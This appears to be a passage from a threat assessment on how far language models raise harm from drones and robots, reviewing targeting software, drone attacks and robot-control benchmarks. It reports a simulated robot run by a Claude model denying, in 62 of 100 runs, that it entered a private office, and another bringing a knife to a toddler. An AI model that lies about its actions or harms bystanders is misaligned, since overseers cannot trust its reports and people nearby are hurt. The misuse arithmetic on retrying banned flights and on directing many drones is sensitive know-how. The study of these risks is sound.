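The Israeli military has used software to recommend targets in Gaza since before language models became popular. The two best-known systems are Gospel, which recommends buildings and other structures, and Lavender, which reportedly rates individuals. Both are reported to sift surveillance and intelligence data and pass suggestions to human officers, which doesn't require a conversation in plain language.

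The Israeli military confirmed Gospel's existence and purpose on its website in November 2023, writing that the system helps it produce targets quickly and gives recommendations to an analyst. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of the general staff, said in an interview published before the war that the military used to produce 50 targets in Gaza in a year, and that its new system produced 100 in a day during the fighting of May 2021. That was a year and a half before ChatGPT came out. Kochavi was praising the system, and his figures are for the number of targets produced, not how many were correct.

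Lavender is far more disputed. The journalist Yuval Abraham described it in April 2024 in +972 Magazine and Local Call, based on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They said the system had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants early in the war. Some said they had spent about 20 seconds on a name before approving a strike, mainly to check that the person was a man. They also said the military knew the system was wrong about one time in ten. If that rate held for a list of 37,000, about 3,700 people would have been on it by mistake.

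The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It described the system as a database for cross-checking intelligence sources and said that analysts must examine each target independently. No outside body has been able to inspect the software or the approval records, so the only evidence for the error rate and the 20-second checks is the officers' testimony. The military and the officers disagree about how much the officers relied on the software, but both describe software that speeds up the search for targets without a language model.

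If the officers' account is right, the number of strikes had come to depend on how fast people could check names rather than how fast they could find them. People could respond to a long list by hiring more analysts or by checking less, which is cheaper but more dangerous.

### Consumer drones and attacks by armed groups

Drones that follow a person have been on sale for about ten years. With DJI's Phantom 4, released in 2016, an owner could tap someone on a screen and the drone would follow them. The American company Skydio began developing tracking software for consumer drones in 2014, at first for filming athletes, and CSIS reports that Skydio later adapted it for military use. Drones that fly a set route are just as common. In the car park example, an owner could send one round the same eleven vehicles every morning without typing any instructions.

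Armed groups were using drones in attacks well before chatbots could have helped them. In October 2016 an Islamic State drone carrying explosives killed two Kurdish fighters in northern Iraq, and during the battle for Mosul the group regularly dropped small munitions from drones. In August 2018 two drones exploded near a parade in Caracas where Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, was speaking. In January 2022 Yemen's Houthi movement, which has had Iranian support, attacked Abu Dhabi with drones and missiles, killing three people.

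Later attacks followed the same pattern. Hamas used drones against Israeli observation towers in October 2023, and criminal and rebel groups in Mexico and Colombia have dropped explosives from drones. The dates alone can't rule out that these groups used a language model, but others had already used the same methods for years.

The record is uneven because groups publicise their successes, governments don't always disclose attacks, and failed attempts may never reach the news. It is therefore better evidence of what drones made possible than of how often people attempted attacks. It also suggests that following a person automatically has mattered less than flying by hand or along a set route. Even some state campaigns rely mainly on set routes. In September 2026, Janes cited a report by the Russian state news agency Tass in which a Russian security source said that most Ukrainian drones attacking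 targets inside Russia fly pre-programmed routes, while people control some of those sent against high-value targets.

### The routes that were already open

Four of the five routes to added harm were open to some degree without a language model.

| Capability | Route already open | What people still had to do |
|---|---|---|
| Machine vision in the last stretch of flight | Less skill needed to operate | Choose the target, in most designs |
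| Menus, maps and game-style controls for swarms | Larger span of control | Write the plan and change it |
| Gospel and Lavender | Faster decisions | Approve each target |
| Consumer drones that follow or fly a route | Less skill needed to operate, and less to build | Choose the person or the route |

States and companies could go further than individuals in building their own systems. Bondar reports that Ukrainian engineers saved time by starting from open-source vision software, and that companies sold finished guidance modules to drone makers. An individual could buy a drone that followed people, but would have needed programming skill to make it do something its maker had not planned.

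Without a language model, these machines could hardly plan for themselves. A drone that selects its own targets still does one job in the way its designers set out. The OFFSET swarm was more flexible, but its mission plans could not adjust to new information. When a plan no longer fit what the robots had found, a commander had to work out what to do next and issue new orders.

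## How reliably do robots carry out instructions given in words?

A robot's reliability depends mostly on what it is told to do. In Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), every language model walked a simulated humanoid to its goal in every attempt, but none succeeded in leaving even one item of laundry in the washing machine. An average over such different tasks is a poor guide to how well a model would direct a drone across a car park. The tasks a study used and the reasons the robot failed at them are more useful.

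### Passing the butter

*Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025) had language models direct a small wheeled robot on an indoor errand. The paper comes from Andon Labs, a San Francisco start-up that tests AI models. The robot had a camera and a laser scanner, and its own software built a map, planned routes and avoided obstacles. The language model called functions to drive a set distance, turn, go to a point on the map, take a photograph and send messages. The robot had no arms, so poor grasping could not explain a failure.

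Six models attempted each of six tasks five times. Three people who did not know the tasks or the building in advance controlled the robot through a web page with the same functions the models had.

| Task | What the robot had to do | Best model (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | Average of six models | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Drive from its dock to the entrance and find the delivered packages | 100% | 63% | 100% |
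| Infer | Work out by looking which package held the butter | 40% | 43% | 100% |
| Absence | Notice that the recipient had left the place marked on the map, and ask where they were | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Wait | Stay until the recipient confirmed taking the butter | 20% | 10% | 67% |
| Plan | Reach a distant place in stages of at most four metres | 40% | 20% | 100% |
| Whole errand | Collect the butter, deliver it and return to the dock within 15 minutes | 40% | 27% | 100% |

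Overall, Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded in 40 per cent of its runs, and people succeeded in 95 per cent of theirs. With five runs per task, one lucky success adds 20 percentage points to a task score, so the ranking of the models is not very reliable, but the gap between models and people is far too large to be due to luck.

The models did worst where they had to detect something about a person. No model detected in any run that the recipient had left. Grok 4 announced that the butter had arrived and sent the robot back to its dock six seconds later, before anyone could have picked the butter up. On the planning task, models repeatedly chose points on a straight line to the destination, even when walls were in the way. Claude Opus 4.1 reached the destination in three of five runs, which Sharrock and colleagues attribute to luck, because failed attempts happened to let the robot drift round a corner.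 Special training for robotics did not help, as Gemini ER 1.5, Google's model for planning robot tasks, scored 27 per cent, below the general-purpose Gemini.

All six models date from 2025 or earlier, and at least some of their weaknesses are smaller in newer models. Andon Labs' *Blueprint-Bench 2* tests how well models can draw the floor plan of a flat from about 20 photographs. The best 2026 model, Gemini 4 Carbon, matches the human score of 0.586, on a scale where guessing scores 0 and a perfect plan scores 1. A model that can do this would probably no longer plan routes through walls. The test involves no people, so it doesn't measure whether a newer model would notice an empty chair.

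### What the models of late 2026 can do

Artificial Analysis gave current models control of a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid robot with 29 joints and three-fingered hands. For each of ten tasks, a model practised in five scenes, kept only the notes and code it had written, and then was tested in ten new scenes with different rooms and lighting. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 43 and the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol in 41.

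Success rates varied widely by task around the average of 61 per cent. Astra never failed at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding a number on an abacus or fitting a part onto a cart that arrived by conveyor, but all the models together got only five dishes into a dishwasher rack in 90 attempts. Huxiu's *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026) describes a similar split in a test on a real robot arm. The earlier GPT-6 Astra put a red block in a bowl 19 times out of 20, but pressed a round puzzle piece into its slot only twice in 20. The puzzle task required more precision, since the block could be a centimetre or two off and still land in the bowl.

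Current models still mostly fail at harder tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 both scored zero for manipulation on Robots' Last Exam, a new set of workplace tasks such as making milk tea, according to Sina's *具身操控双双封0！这份考卷把Fable、Astra丢进真实职场「做奶茶、打咖啡、当收银」* (2026). *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), by Playground, a company that ranks robot-control systems, reports that the best language model fully finishes one in ten of the hardest tasks on a leading test on real robots. Each finished task takes about 30 minutes and $115 of computing.

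These figures may soon be out of date. Playground tracks five older tests. The share of their tasks that the best system completes at least 80 per cent of the time rose by eight points in a year, then from 25 to 43 per cent in the next three months. If the recent pace holds for another year, Playground projects that the best model will finish about nine in ten of those hardest tasks. At the average pace of the past two years, it would finish about a quarter. Both forecasts show improvement, but they are too far apart to be much use for planning.

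A short list of ready-made functions doesn't guarantee reliability. Toropov (2026), in *Modern LLMs as robot control policies*, describes an experiment by the data company Toloka in which GPT-6 Astra controlled a two-armed robot. Astra succeeded 25 per cent of the time on a simple test when it chose from prepared movements by reading their descriptions, but 90 per cent of the time on a harder test when it watched the camera images and directed the movements itself. Prepared movements work only if they suit the object in front of the robot. This is a serious limit for grasping, where objects vary widely, but a much smaller one for flying to a point.

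### When one word decides the result

The wording of an instruction can also decide whether a robot controlled by a vision-language-action model does anything useful. Watts and Cui searched for such cases and found many. For example, the model π0.5 nearly always fails when the instruction calls a stove a hot plate. They had a language model propose phrases that differed by a single edit, then ran π0.5 on each phrase in 50 simulated scenes. "Fire up the stove" worked every time, while "turn on the stove" worked 6 per cent of the time. Replacing "plate" with "dish" lowered the success rate by 56 percentage points. In another case, changing "Pepsi" to "pepsi" raised it by 44 points.

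The researchers were looking for extreme cases, so these examples do not show how often an ordinary user would run into trouble. They also compared 426 pairs of phrases for π0.5 without correcting for the number of comparisons, and they estimate that about 21 pairs would look significant by chance. A gap of 100% to 2% over 50 runs each is too large to be chance, but some of the smaller gaps may not be real.

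The gaps appeared mainly on tasks that π0.5 had practised in its final stage of training, where 44 per cent of the pairs showed a large difference. On tasks it had not practised, 5 per cent did, roughly what chance alone would produce. Similarly, deliberately convoluted phrasing cut success on practised tasks from 97 to 47 per cent, while success on the others stayed at about 50 per cent regardless of wording.

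*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) seems to show the opposite, since rewording instructions lowered success less on average than almost any other change. The researchers took ten models that did well on LIBERO, a popular set of simulated tabletop tasks, and changed one thing at a time, such as the camera angle, the lighting, the robot's starting position or the wording. To find out why rewording did so little damage, they deleted the instruction. OpenVLA-OFT, one of the strongest models, still picked up the right groceries about as often. When they instead asked for a different object in the same scene, such as the tomato sauce rather than the alphabet soup, success fell almost to zero because the robots tended to go for the original object.

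A robot can ignore an instruction in one setting and depend on a single word of it in another. Suppose a drone is trained on recordings from one car park, and in every recording the drone photographs the white van. It can learn to photograph the van whenever it sees the car park, regardless of the instruction. If the recordings instead include ten different jobs in the same car park, the drone can't tell from the picture which job to do, so it has to use the instruction. But if each job always came with the same sentence, such as "photograph the white van", the drone can treat that sentence as a label and may not recognise "photograph the pale van".

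*Grounded Semantic Re-Binding for Robust Instruction Generalization in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Yin and Zhang, 2026) examines the internal signals of models in the second situation. It uses ten LIBERO tasks that start from the same scene, so only the words distinguish them. When the orders were reworded, the success rate of a model called VLA-Adapter fell from 98 to 47 per cent. Yin and Zhang then ran an original order and its rewording side by side and, just before the last stage of the network that produces movement, replaced the signal from the reworded order with the signal from the original. Success rose from 60 to 96 per cent. In π0.5, reworded orders produced movements closest to those of the correct task 94 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent by chance. So the network had usually identified the correct task, but the part that moves the arm mishandled an unfamiliar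 version of the signal.

Two newer studies measure the effects of wording and appearance separately. In one, *Colosseum V2* (2026), Morgan, Oh and colleagues trained two systems on the same 28 simulated tasks. These were ACT, a small network without prior training on web pictures and text, and π0.5. Rewording an instruction changed ACT's success by less than 1 per cent, probably because ACT ignores the instruction. On two-armed tasks, π0.5 lost 64 per cent of its successes when the instruction was reworded and 72 per cent when it was removed. Changes in colour, lighting and camera position affected ACT more, reducing its success by about 29 per cent and that of π0.5 by between 8 and 10 per cent. Both systems performed poorly even without any changes, and π0.5 completed only 13 per cent of the two-armed tasks.

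*IndustrialVLA-Bench* (Wang, Rao and colleagues, 2026) compared six publicly released systems with success rates of 96.5 to 98.1 per cent on the standard LIBERO tasks. Success fell to between 51 and 82 per cent when the instructions were reworded, and to between 71 and 85 per cent with changes to the camera, robot, lighting and layout. The systems that coped best with those changes were not the ones that coped best with rewording. The size of the drop also depended on who had written the new wording, with the six systems averaging 84 per cent on one published set of rewordings and 71 per cent on another. All the trials were simulated, and the team had fully confirmed its set-up for only three of the systems.

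These failures reduce the estimated uplift from language. A menu sends the robot the same words each time, so a person who presses "switch on the stove" avoids the failure that "hot plate" would have caused. In the terms of the four conditions, C − B can therefore be negative. Watts and Cui's remedy partly restores the menu's fixed wording. A language model writes ten to twenty rules based on which phrasings worked, such as keeping the word "plate" and never using "dish". Another model then rewrites each order by these rules before the robot starts. This raised the older π0's success on 12 new tasks by 16 to 27 per cent of its previous level. An orchestrator that calls fixed functions is probably less affected, because large language models handle synonyms well and the detector receives "white van" however the user phrased it.

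### Six steps at 90 per cent

Most useful orders take several steps, and a chain of fairly reliable steps can be unreliable as a whole. If every step must succeed, and success at one does not affect the next, then

chance of completing the order = p^n

where p is the chance that a step succeeds and n is the number of steps. Six steps at 90 per cent give 0.9^6, or about 53 per cent. To complete the whole order 95 per cent of the time, the robot would need to succeed at each step about 99 per cent of the time.

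The formula can mislead when the steps aren't independent or when a test of one step is harder than the step itself. In *Butter-Bench*, Gemini 2.5 Pro never detected that the recipient was absent, so its scores on the five separate tasks multiply to zero. Yet it completed the whole errand in two of five runs. In the whole errand, the robot could travel more than four metres at a time and the model could ask up to ten questions.

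Retries help a great deal if something detects the failure. Let c be the share of failures that a check catches, and allow one retry per step:

chance that a step succeeds = p + (1 − p) × c × p

If each attempt at a step has a 90 per cent chance of success, and the robot retries once whenever a check detects a failure, a perfect check raises the success rate to 99 per cent for each step and 94 per cent for all six. If the check catches only half the failures, the robot completes all six steps 71 per cent of the time. Both results assume that the robot can try again, as it can after missing a photograph but not after dropping a glass.

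In experiments on RoboColiseum, a simulated test platform, removing feedback or memory made the system less reliable. Wallstreetcn's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4* reports that success at following instructions fell from 90 to 80 per cent when researchers stopped telling the model how far each movement had missed its target. The model also needed twice as many planning decisions, and the average task took 58 minutes instead of 33. In a separate trial with four arrangements of a block-and-box puzzle, the full system solved all four. Without a record of its earlier actions, it solved two, and in the other two it picked up the block and then kept repeating the same failed placement. The trial was very small, but the failure is easy to understand, because repeating an action only helps when the mistake was due to chance.

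A model can do better on a new attempt when it remembers its earlier failures. In *DrivingBench*, Ramabadran, Mahns and Gessler let language models drive a real Toyota Corolla through a course of cones, with a person ready to brake. Each model had up to three attempts in one continuous conversation. GPT-6 Astra covered 49 per cent of the course on its first attempt and all of it on its second. Claude Fable 5.1 covered 9 per cent, then 10, then 45. Astra's successful run took over five minutes for 135 metres, well below walking pace.

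Someone or something still has to notice when a robot fails, and the model's own report may be wrong. Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026), in *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, put Claude models in control of a simulated robot in six everyday situations designed to provoke failures. In 62 of 100 runs, Fable 5.1 denied having entered a private office when it knew or suspected that it had. A sensor is a better check, but some tasks are much easier to check than others. A drone's satellite position shows whether it has reached a point, while no single reading shows whether a plate is sitting properly in a rack.

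### From household tasks to misuse

The poor results with dishes and laundry are weak evidence that language models would also direct drones poorly. Sending a drone to a point requires no grasping or precise contact, and narrow systems already do the flying. The most similar task in the humanoid tests was walking to a goal, the one task that every model had mastered.

*Butter-Bench* is harder to dismiss, because its robot did not handle objects either. It failed because the models misread the situation. Finding a person who has moved takes some of the same judgement, so the score of zero on the absence task is relevant to misuse, although it comes from older models.

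Drone-Bench, also from Andon Labs, is the published test closest to the threat. Its five parts are mapping the surroundings, working out the drone's position, flying without collisions, spotting a chosen person and following them (Bloj, 2026, *Le dernier modèle d’OpenAI peut opérer un drone pour «surveiller» des individus*). GPT-6 Astra was the first model to pass all five. According to Anthropic, which worked on the evaluation, a model passes a part by doing at least as well as the Andon Labs team did with AI help. But the model writes the drone's software rather than directing the drone live, so the test measures engineering help. Claude's work with a robot dog in *Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026) was also largely engineering help.

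| Published task | What it shares with misuse | What makes it different |
|---|---|---|
| Walking a humanoid to a goal (Artificial Analysis) | Sending a machine to a place | Simulated, and nobody tries to stop it |
| Driving a cone course (Ramabadran and colleagues) | Live direction of a real vehicle | A fixed course at very low speed, with a person at the brake |
| Drone-Bench (Bloj) | Finding and following a person | The model writes software and does not take live orders |
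| Noticing an absent recipient (Sharrock and colleagues) | A person is not where the map puts them | The person is willing to be found, and the models are from 2025 |
| Reworded orders for robot arms (Fei and colleagues) | Orders in everyday language | Tabletop tasks, and a design that most drones do not use |
| Loading dishes or fitting a puzzle piece (Huxiu) | Very little | Success depends on precise contact |

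People who mean harm may also need less reliability than a manufacturer does. A company that sells home robots has to answer for anything they break over thousands of errands, while someone who wants a single success can keep trying. If an order works 53 per cent of the time, the chance that it works at least once in three independent attempts is about 90 per cent.

How much that helps depends on what a failure costs. Suppose the owner of the car park has banned drones, and somebody wants a photograph of the white van anyway. Each flight succeeds with probability p. Each failed flight has a probability q of ending the matter, because the drone is lost or the owner catches the pilot. If the person keeps trying until one or the other happens,

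chance of eventually getting the photograph = p / (p + (1 − p) × q)

If a drone succeeds in 10 per cent of attempts and one in ten failures prevents another attempt, a person who keeps trying eventually succeeds 53 per cent of the time, as often as someone who has a single attempt with a much better drone. If half of all failures prevent another attempt, the person succeeds only 18 per cent of the time. Being able to retry therefore makes a poor system useful mainly where failures have few consequences for the user and nobody notices them. Slow systems are easier to notice, because people have more time to see a machine that needs half an hour per task.

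A robot that often fails to carry out instructions can still hurt people, and a user who doesn't care about bystanders has no reason to stop after one failure. Bhamidipaty and colleagues found that Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a knife to a toddler in 30 of 100 simulated runs, even though the Claude models nearly always behaved safely when they were given the same situations as written questions. The robot did harm because the model had misinterpreted the scene.

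When a robot makes a mistake, the person instructing it may be the one standing nearest to it. During the *Butter-Bench* trials, a model drove its robot over the edge of a flight of stairs while moving closer to photograph the stairs as a warning to the researchers.

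## How much of the result comes from the language model's reasoning?

When a robot carries out an order, the result depends partly on the language model and partly on the prewritten functions it calls. One way to separate the two contributions is to keep the task the same and remove the functions step by step, as Fu and colleagues did with 12 language models in their *CaP-X* experiments. The models had little to work out for themselves when engineers had built good functions. With only basic functions, most of their first attempts failed, but reasoning over repeated attempts recovered much of the lost performance.

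### Taking the ready-made functions away

The experiments used seven simulated tasks for robot arms, including lifting a cube, wiping up a spill, fitting a peg into a hole and passing an object from one arm to another. The researchers ran 100 trials of each task at each level of help.

At the easiest level, the model had ready-made functions, and the simulator supplied the exact position of every object. At the next level, the functions had to find the objects in camera images, so any drop in success came from perception rather than planning. The third level replaced the ready-made functions with the basic ones they were built from and included examples of how to use each. The hardest level removed the examples.

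Taking away a single function can leave the model with a lot to do. A program with ready-made functions can find a good way to grasp the red cube in one line of code, but Gemini 3 Pro, the strongest of the 12 models, needed about 20 lines to do this with basic functions. Its program took a picture, found the cube's outline, planned several grasps, chose one and converted it from the camera's coordinates to the room's. For the task of stacking cubes, the model took about 10 seconds to write a program with ready-made functions and 24 seconds with basic ones.

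The average success rate rose with each step from basic to ready-made functions. At the hardest level, the best models succeeded just over 30 per cent of the time, 56 percentage points below programs written by experts, according to the project's web page, *LMs Can Zero-Shot on Robotics Tasks*. Ready-made functions helped small and open-weight models most, because many of the programs these models wrote with basic functions would not run.

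The experts were seven of the paper's authors, each with at least two years' experience of programming robots. Their programs succeeded 88.5 per cent of the time, but the experts could test and rewrite them. The simple tasks took them a few hours each. The peg task and the two-armed handover took two to three weeks each, including time spent comparing functions and keeping up with software changes. The models had to get their programs right first time, so the 56-point gap reflects the experts' chance to test and rewrite as well as the difference in skill.

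An expert's finished program runs without further reasoning. If someone put it behind a button, it would be close to condition B, the fixed menu, and more reliable than any model's first attempt. The experts did the reasoning in advance, but only for those seven tasks.

### Seeing the error and trying again

Fu and colleagues also let the models read a first program's output and error messages and then write another program, starting from wherever the robot had left things. This helped most models. Adding a camera image gave worse results than error messages alone, possibly because the models had little training in combining code with pictures of robots at work. Having a second model describe in words what had changed in the scene helped much more.

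With these descriptions and several attempts, Gemini 3 Pro did better with basic functions than it had in a single attempt with ready-made ones. For that model, feedback and retries more than made up for the lack of ready-made functions.

CaP-Agent0, a system the team built from these findings, adds two more aids. It has nine helper functions that Gemini 3 Pro selected from earlier programs, and at each turn it generates nine candidate programs, which another model call combines into one. CaP-Agent0 matched or beat the experts on four of the seven tasks. Some of that success again came from preparation, because the helper functions were taken from successful runs on the same seven tasks. The system could also change its program partway through a trial, while the experts' programs were fixed.

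In one demonstration on a real robot arm, CaP-Agent0 was told to place a blue cube on a yellow one. The blue cube was at the bottom of a tower, with the yellow cube above it and a green cube on top. Picking up the blue cube first would have pulled the tower down. CaP-Agent0 moved the green cube aside, then the yellow one, and then placed the blue cube on the yellow. The order didn't mention the green cube or the tower, so the model had to work out the extra steps from the scene.

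Two other simulated tasks are more like finding the white van, because the object could start out of view. A wheeled humanoid robot had to find and pick up a radio or a drinks can, with 25 trials for each.

| Program | Got within a metre of the radio | Picked up the radio | Got within a metre of the can | Picked up the can |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's single program, basic functions | 72% | 24% | 52% | 32% |
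| CaP-Agent0 | 80% | 56% | 84% | 72% |
| Experts' program | 88% | 36% | 80% | 72% |

The robot often drove so close to the radio that it lost sight of it. CaP-Agent0 could then move the robot to get a better view. CaP-Agent0's lead over the experts on the radio could be luck, because there were only 25 trials. The figures for getting within a metre are more relevant to a drone, which usually has to reach or see something rather than grasp it. Feedback hardly improved those figures for the radio but greatly improved them for the can, which was small and easy to miss.

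Replanning cannot make up for every weakness in the functions. On another 30 simulated tasks, in which the researchers swapped the objects' positions or changed the order, CaP-Agent0 succeeded only 18 per cent of the time. When it looked for the alphabet soup, its detector often marked the tomato sauce instead.

### Stronger models need less help

The models in these experiments date from 2025 or earlier. *VIA* (Hu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models without giving them ready-made functions for finding or grasping objects. The model looked at images of the scene and chose where the gripper should go. In one version, the gripper moved as soon as the model gave a command. In the other, the model could first place a virtual gripper in the picture, check its position and adjust it. Each OpenAI model attempted each of six simulated tasks ten times.

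| Version | GPT-5.6 Terra | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate commands | 7% | 25% | 93% |
| Virtual gripper first | 38% | 73% | 100% |

Any estimate of how much the model's reasoning contributes has to specify both the model and the functions available to it, because these results don't support a single fixed share. Starting from Terra with immediate commands, adding the virtual gripper raises the success rate by about 30 percentage points, and switching to Astra raises it by nearly 90. The two gains can't both apply in full, because the success rate would then be well over 100 per cent. A good interface helps a weak model far more than a strong one, which gains very little from it.

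A stronger model may also see better or place things more precisely, which is different from reasoning better. One task in the study was to balance two blocks side by side on a third. All six models, three from OpenAI and three from Anthropic, worked out that they should turn the bottom block by 45 degrees to give the other two more support, but only Astra succeeded every time. The other five each succeeded in between zero and four of their ten attempts, mostly because they could not place the blocks within the error of about eight millimetres that the task allowed.

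On a real mobile robot, Astra succeeded in 24 of 25 trials of tasks such as folding a towel and pulling a lamp chain. In one trial, it failed to clean a mark by holding a wipe in the gripper, so it dropped the wipe on the table and pushed it around with the gripper closed, although no engineer had supplied a function for that. But the system is slow and, as Hu and colleagues point out, unsuitable for tasks with fast-moving objects.

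### A model on a single workstation

People can also get useful reasoning from a model that no company can switch off. In *Generalizing Manipulation Skills with a Local Coding Agent* (2026), Talwar, Nijs and colleagues used Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight model with 27 billion parameters, to control a real robot arm. The model ran on one workstation with a professional graphics card. It could use nine basic operations, such as taking a picture, moving the gripper and lowering it until it touched something.

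The model also had written guides of about 200 to 300 lines each to tasks with particular toys. For example, one guide explained how to stack a small blue cup on a larger one, and the model then had to stack cups of other sizes and colours. It completed 30 of 45 trials without anyone stepping in. It succeeded in 20 of 25 trials with cups, but in only 7 of 15 where it had to fit blocks into the matching holes of a shape sorter. Trials took between 3.4 and 67.5 minutes.

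Depending on the task, between 71 and 85 per cent of the model's output was reasoning text, written before it acted or answered. The team did not report a comparison with reasoning switched off, so this figure does not show how much of the success came from reasoning. More useful evidence comes from 10 of the 30 successful trials, in which the model started from a wrong assumption and corrected it. If it had not corrected itself and had failed all ten, its success rate would have fallen from 67 to 44 per cent. The effect of reasoning could be larger, since the model may have needed it in the other 20 as well.

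Some failures show how limited this reasoning still was. In one trial, the model measured the gap around a hole in nine ways without checking that it was the right hole. In another, it spent 40 minutes varying a block's angle or its position, but never both together.

After each of 17 successful trials, the researchers rearranged the objects and asked the model to repeat the task in the same session. The model took about half as long and produced a third as much output, and 16 of the 17 repeats needed no help. It could reuse the measurements and programs from its first attempt. Much of the reasoning was therefore needed only once, as when the experts spent weeks on a program that anyone could then run.

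### Replacing the model with something simpler

Directing a robot seems to take more than a little reasoning, even when the functions are good. Fu and colleagues tested a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-Coder, which has seven billion parameters. Even with ready-made functions, it stacked one cube on another only 4 per cent of the time. One of its programs moved the gripper to the correct place above the green cube and opened it without first picking up the red cube.

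The team then trained the model by trial and error on three tasks, rewarding programs that worked. Its average success rate on them rose from 20 to 72 per cent. On a real robot arm, its success rate at stacking rose from 12 to 76 per cent, close to the 84 per cent that the experts' program achieved. So even with good functions, a model has to put the steps in the right order, but a small model can learn to do that for tasks chosen in advance.

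Another possible replacement is a classical planner, a search program that does not use a language model. It needs a list of facts, a list of actions with their conditions and effects, and a goal. It searches for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. For the inspection drone, one fact might be that the van is out of view, and "photograph" would be an action that requires the van to be in view. The planner would therefore produce a sequence in which the drone turns before it takes the photograph.

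Classical planners do very well when their lists of facts and actions are complete. In *EvoPlan* (2026), the planner Fast Downward solved every problem in which all the facts were known and the goal used the same words as the list of actions. *Can LLM-Reasoning Models Replace Classical Planning?* (2025) compared nine language models with the same planner, and the best language model solved 63.4 per cent of the problems. In *UniDomain* (2025), a planner with a list of actions prepared from recorded robot demonstrations succeeded on 85 per cent of tasks, more than the language models that did their own planning.

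A language model can also translate the order into the planner's format and leave the planning to the planner. *PDDLCoder* (2026), which works this way, solved 89.6 per cent of its test problems, while two methods in which the language model did the planning solved 74.5 and 69.8 per cent. This is good evidence that translation can be enough when the situation is fully described. But translation is itself difficult. Two earlier systems that translated for a planner solved only 45.3 and 34.9 per cent, and such systems often write descriptions that the planner can't process.

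A planner has more trouble when it must discover the facts as it goes. *EvoPlan* combines planning with a 32-billion-parameter language model and solved 98.5 per cent of 134 text-based household tasks that required exploration. Its success rate was the same when the goal used the word "hot" and the list of actions used "heated". A simulator gave the system descriptions of what was visible, so the test did not measure whether it could recognise objects in camera images.

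A menu would prevent some of the mistakes that language models make. *Lang2Manip* (2025) describes a language model that passes instructions to conventional motion-planning software. The system completed 17 of 20 trials, and the model made errors in two, such as leaving out a required value or putting actions in a nonsensical order. A menu can require the user to fill in every box before the system starts.

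### Which comparisons exist

Researchers have separately tested existing controls (A), a fixed menu (B), a language model limited to the menu's functions (C), and a language model allowed to write code and replan (D). No study appears to have tested all four on the same task with the same people.

| Difference | Closest evidence | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| B − A: packaging the functions | Ukrainian hit rates with and without machine vision | A trial with the same pilots in both conditions |
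| C − B: giving orders in language | No direct comparison | The same people using a menu and a language model with identical functions |
| D − C: reasoning and replanning | Fu and colleagues' retries with ready-made functions; TypeFly's search for an apple behind a chair | Current models, and a person or vehicle that tries to get away |

*Butter-Bench* comes closest to filling the middle row because people and models used the same functions. But nobody gave the models orders during the errand, so the test compared a person's judgement with a model's rather than two ways for a person to give orders.

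The best estimates of D − C come from the trials in which models kept the ready-made functions and could also see their errors and try again. CaP-Agent0 is less suitable for this estimate because its design removed most of those functions and added several other aids at the same time.

### Is translation alone enough for serious harm?

The language model may need to do little reasoning, because existing software already does the part of the job that causes the harm, such as following a vehicle or steering a drone over the last stretch of its flight. The model only has to start the right function with the right target. The experts' programs show that a machine can be reliable without reasoning while it runs, and Qwen2.5-Coder shows that a small model can learn to put a few steps in order. Someone who means harm can also choose a task that the functions already handle well.

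This is a good argument that a machine directed by a mere translator could be dangerous, but a much weaker one that the translator adds to the danger. If the functions do nearly everything, a person can start them from a menu, and C − B will be close to zero or even negative. Translation is most useful when there are too many functions to search through, as with SayCan's 551 skills, or when an order combines them in a way no menu covers. Even then, the situation has to stay predictable enough that nobody needs to change the plan.

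The argument against leaving reasoning out of the threat model is that real situations rarely stay predictable. Vans drive away and lorries block the view. TypeFly's drone never reached the hidden apple without replanning, and the wheeled humanoid usually failed to pick up the radio with a single program. None of these tests included an opponent, who would change the situation on purpose. A person who uses a current model for translation also gets its reasoning. A threat model without reasoning therefore describes either a drone that fails when the van has gone, which is a weak threat, or a person who watches the drone and gives it new orders, which is a different threat.

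But replanning does not always require a language model. An engineer can write a rule that makes the drone circle and look again. A classical planner can find another route if its facts include the obstacle. A person watching the video can type "try the loading bay", much as the OFFSET commanders gave their swarm new orders when a plan no longer fitted the situation.

The evidence so far better supports the second position on added harm. Several experiments have found that models do much better when they can see what went wrong and try again, but none has shown that people do better with a language model than with a menu of the same functions. The first position is strongest when one person is watching one machine, because that person can replan.

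It holds up much less well when one person directs many machines. Suppose each drone needs a new decision every T minutes, on average, and the person takes h minutes to make it. If the model handles a share r of those decisions correctly without help, then

largest number of drones one person can direct = T / (h × (1 − r))

If each drone needs a decision every ten minutes and each decision takes a person one minute, one person can direct at most ten drones when the model only translates orders. The limit rises to 20 if the model can handle half of the decisions, and to 100 if it can handle nine in ten. These numbers are invented, and the formula assumes that the person never rests and that the drones never need help at the same moment. A model that only translates orders can still raise the limit by shortening the time each decision takes, but only if typing an order is quicker than choosing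 it from a menu.

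## How much does a language model help people build and program such systems?

A language model can still help with engineering even if it is slow and makes many mistakes, because somebody can test and fix the program before the machine starts. The evidence for this kind of help is better than the evidence for live direction. It includes a small controlled experiment, simulator tests and records of people who used a model to work on real weapons.

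### Two teams and a robot dog

In August 2025, eight Anthropic employees, none of them roboticists, tried to program two robot dogs to fetch beach balls. Ilie and colleagues split them at random into two teams of four. One team could use Claude, and the other could use only the internet.

The teams first steered the dogs with the manufacturer's controls to learn what the machines could do. Next they had to connect their own computers to their dog, get data from its camera and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light), and write a program for steering it. Finally, they had to write a program that would make the dog find the ball and bring it back without anyone steering.

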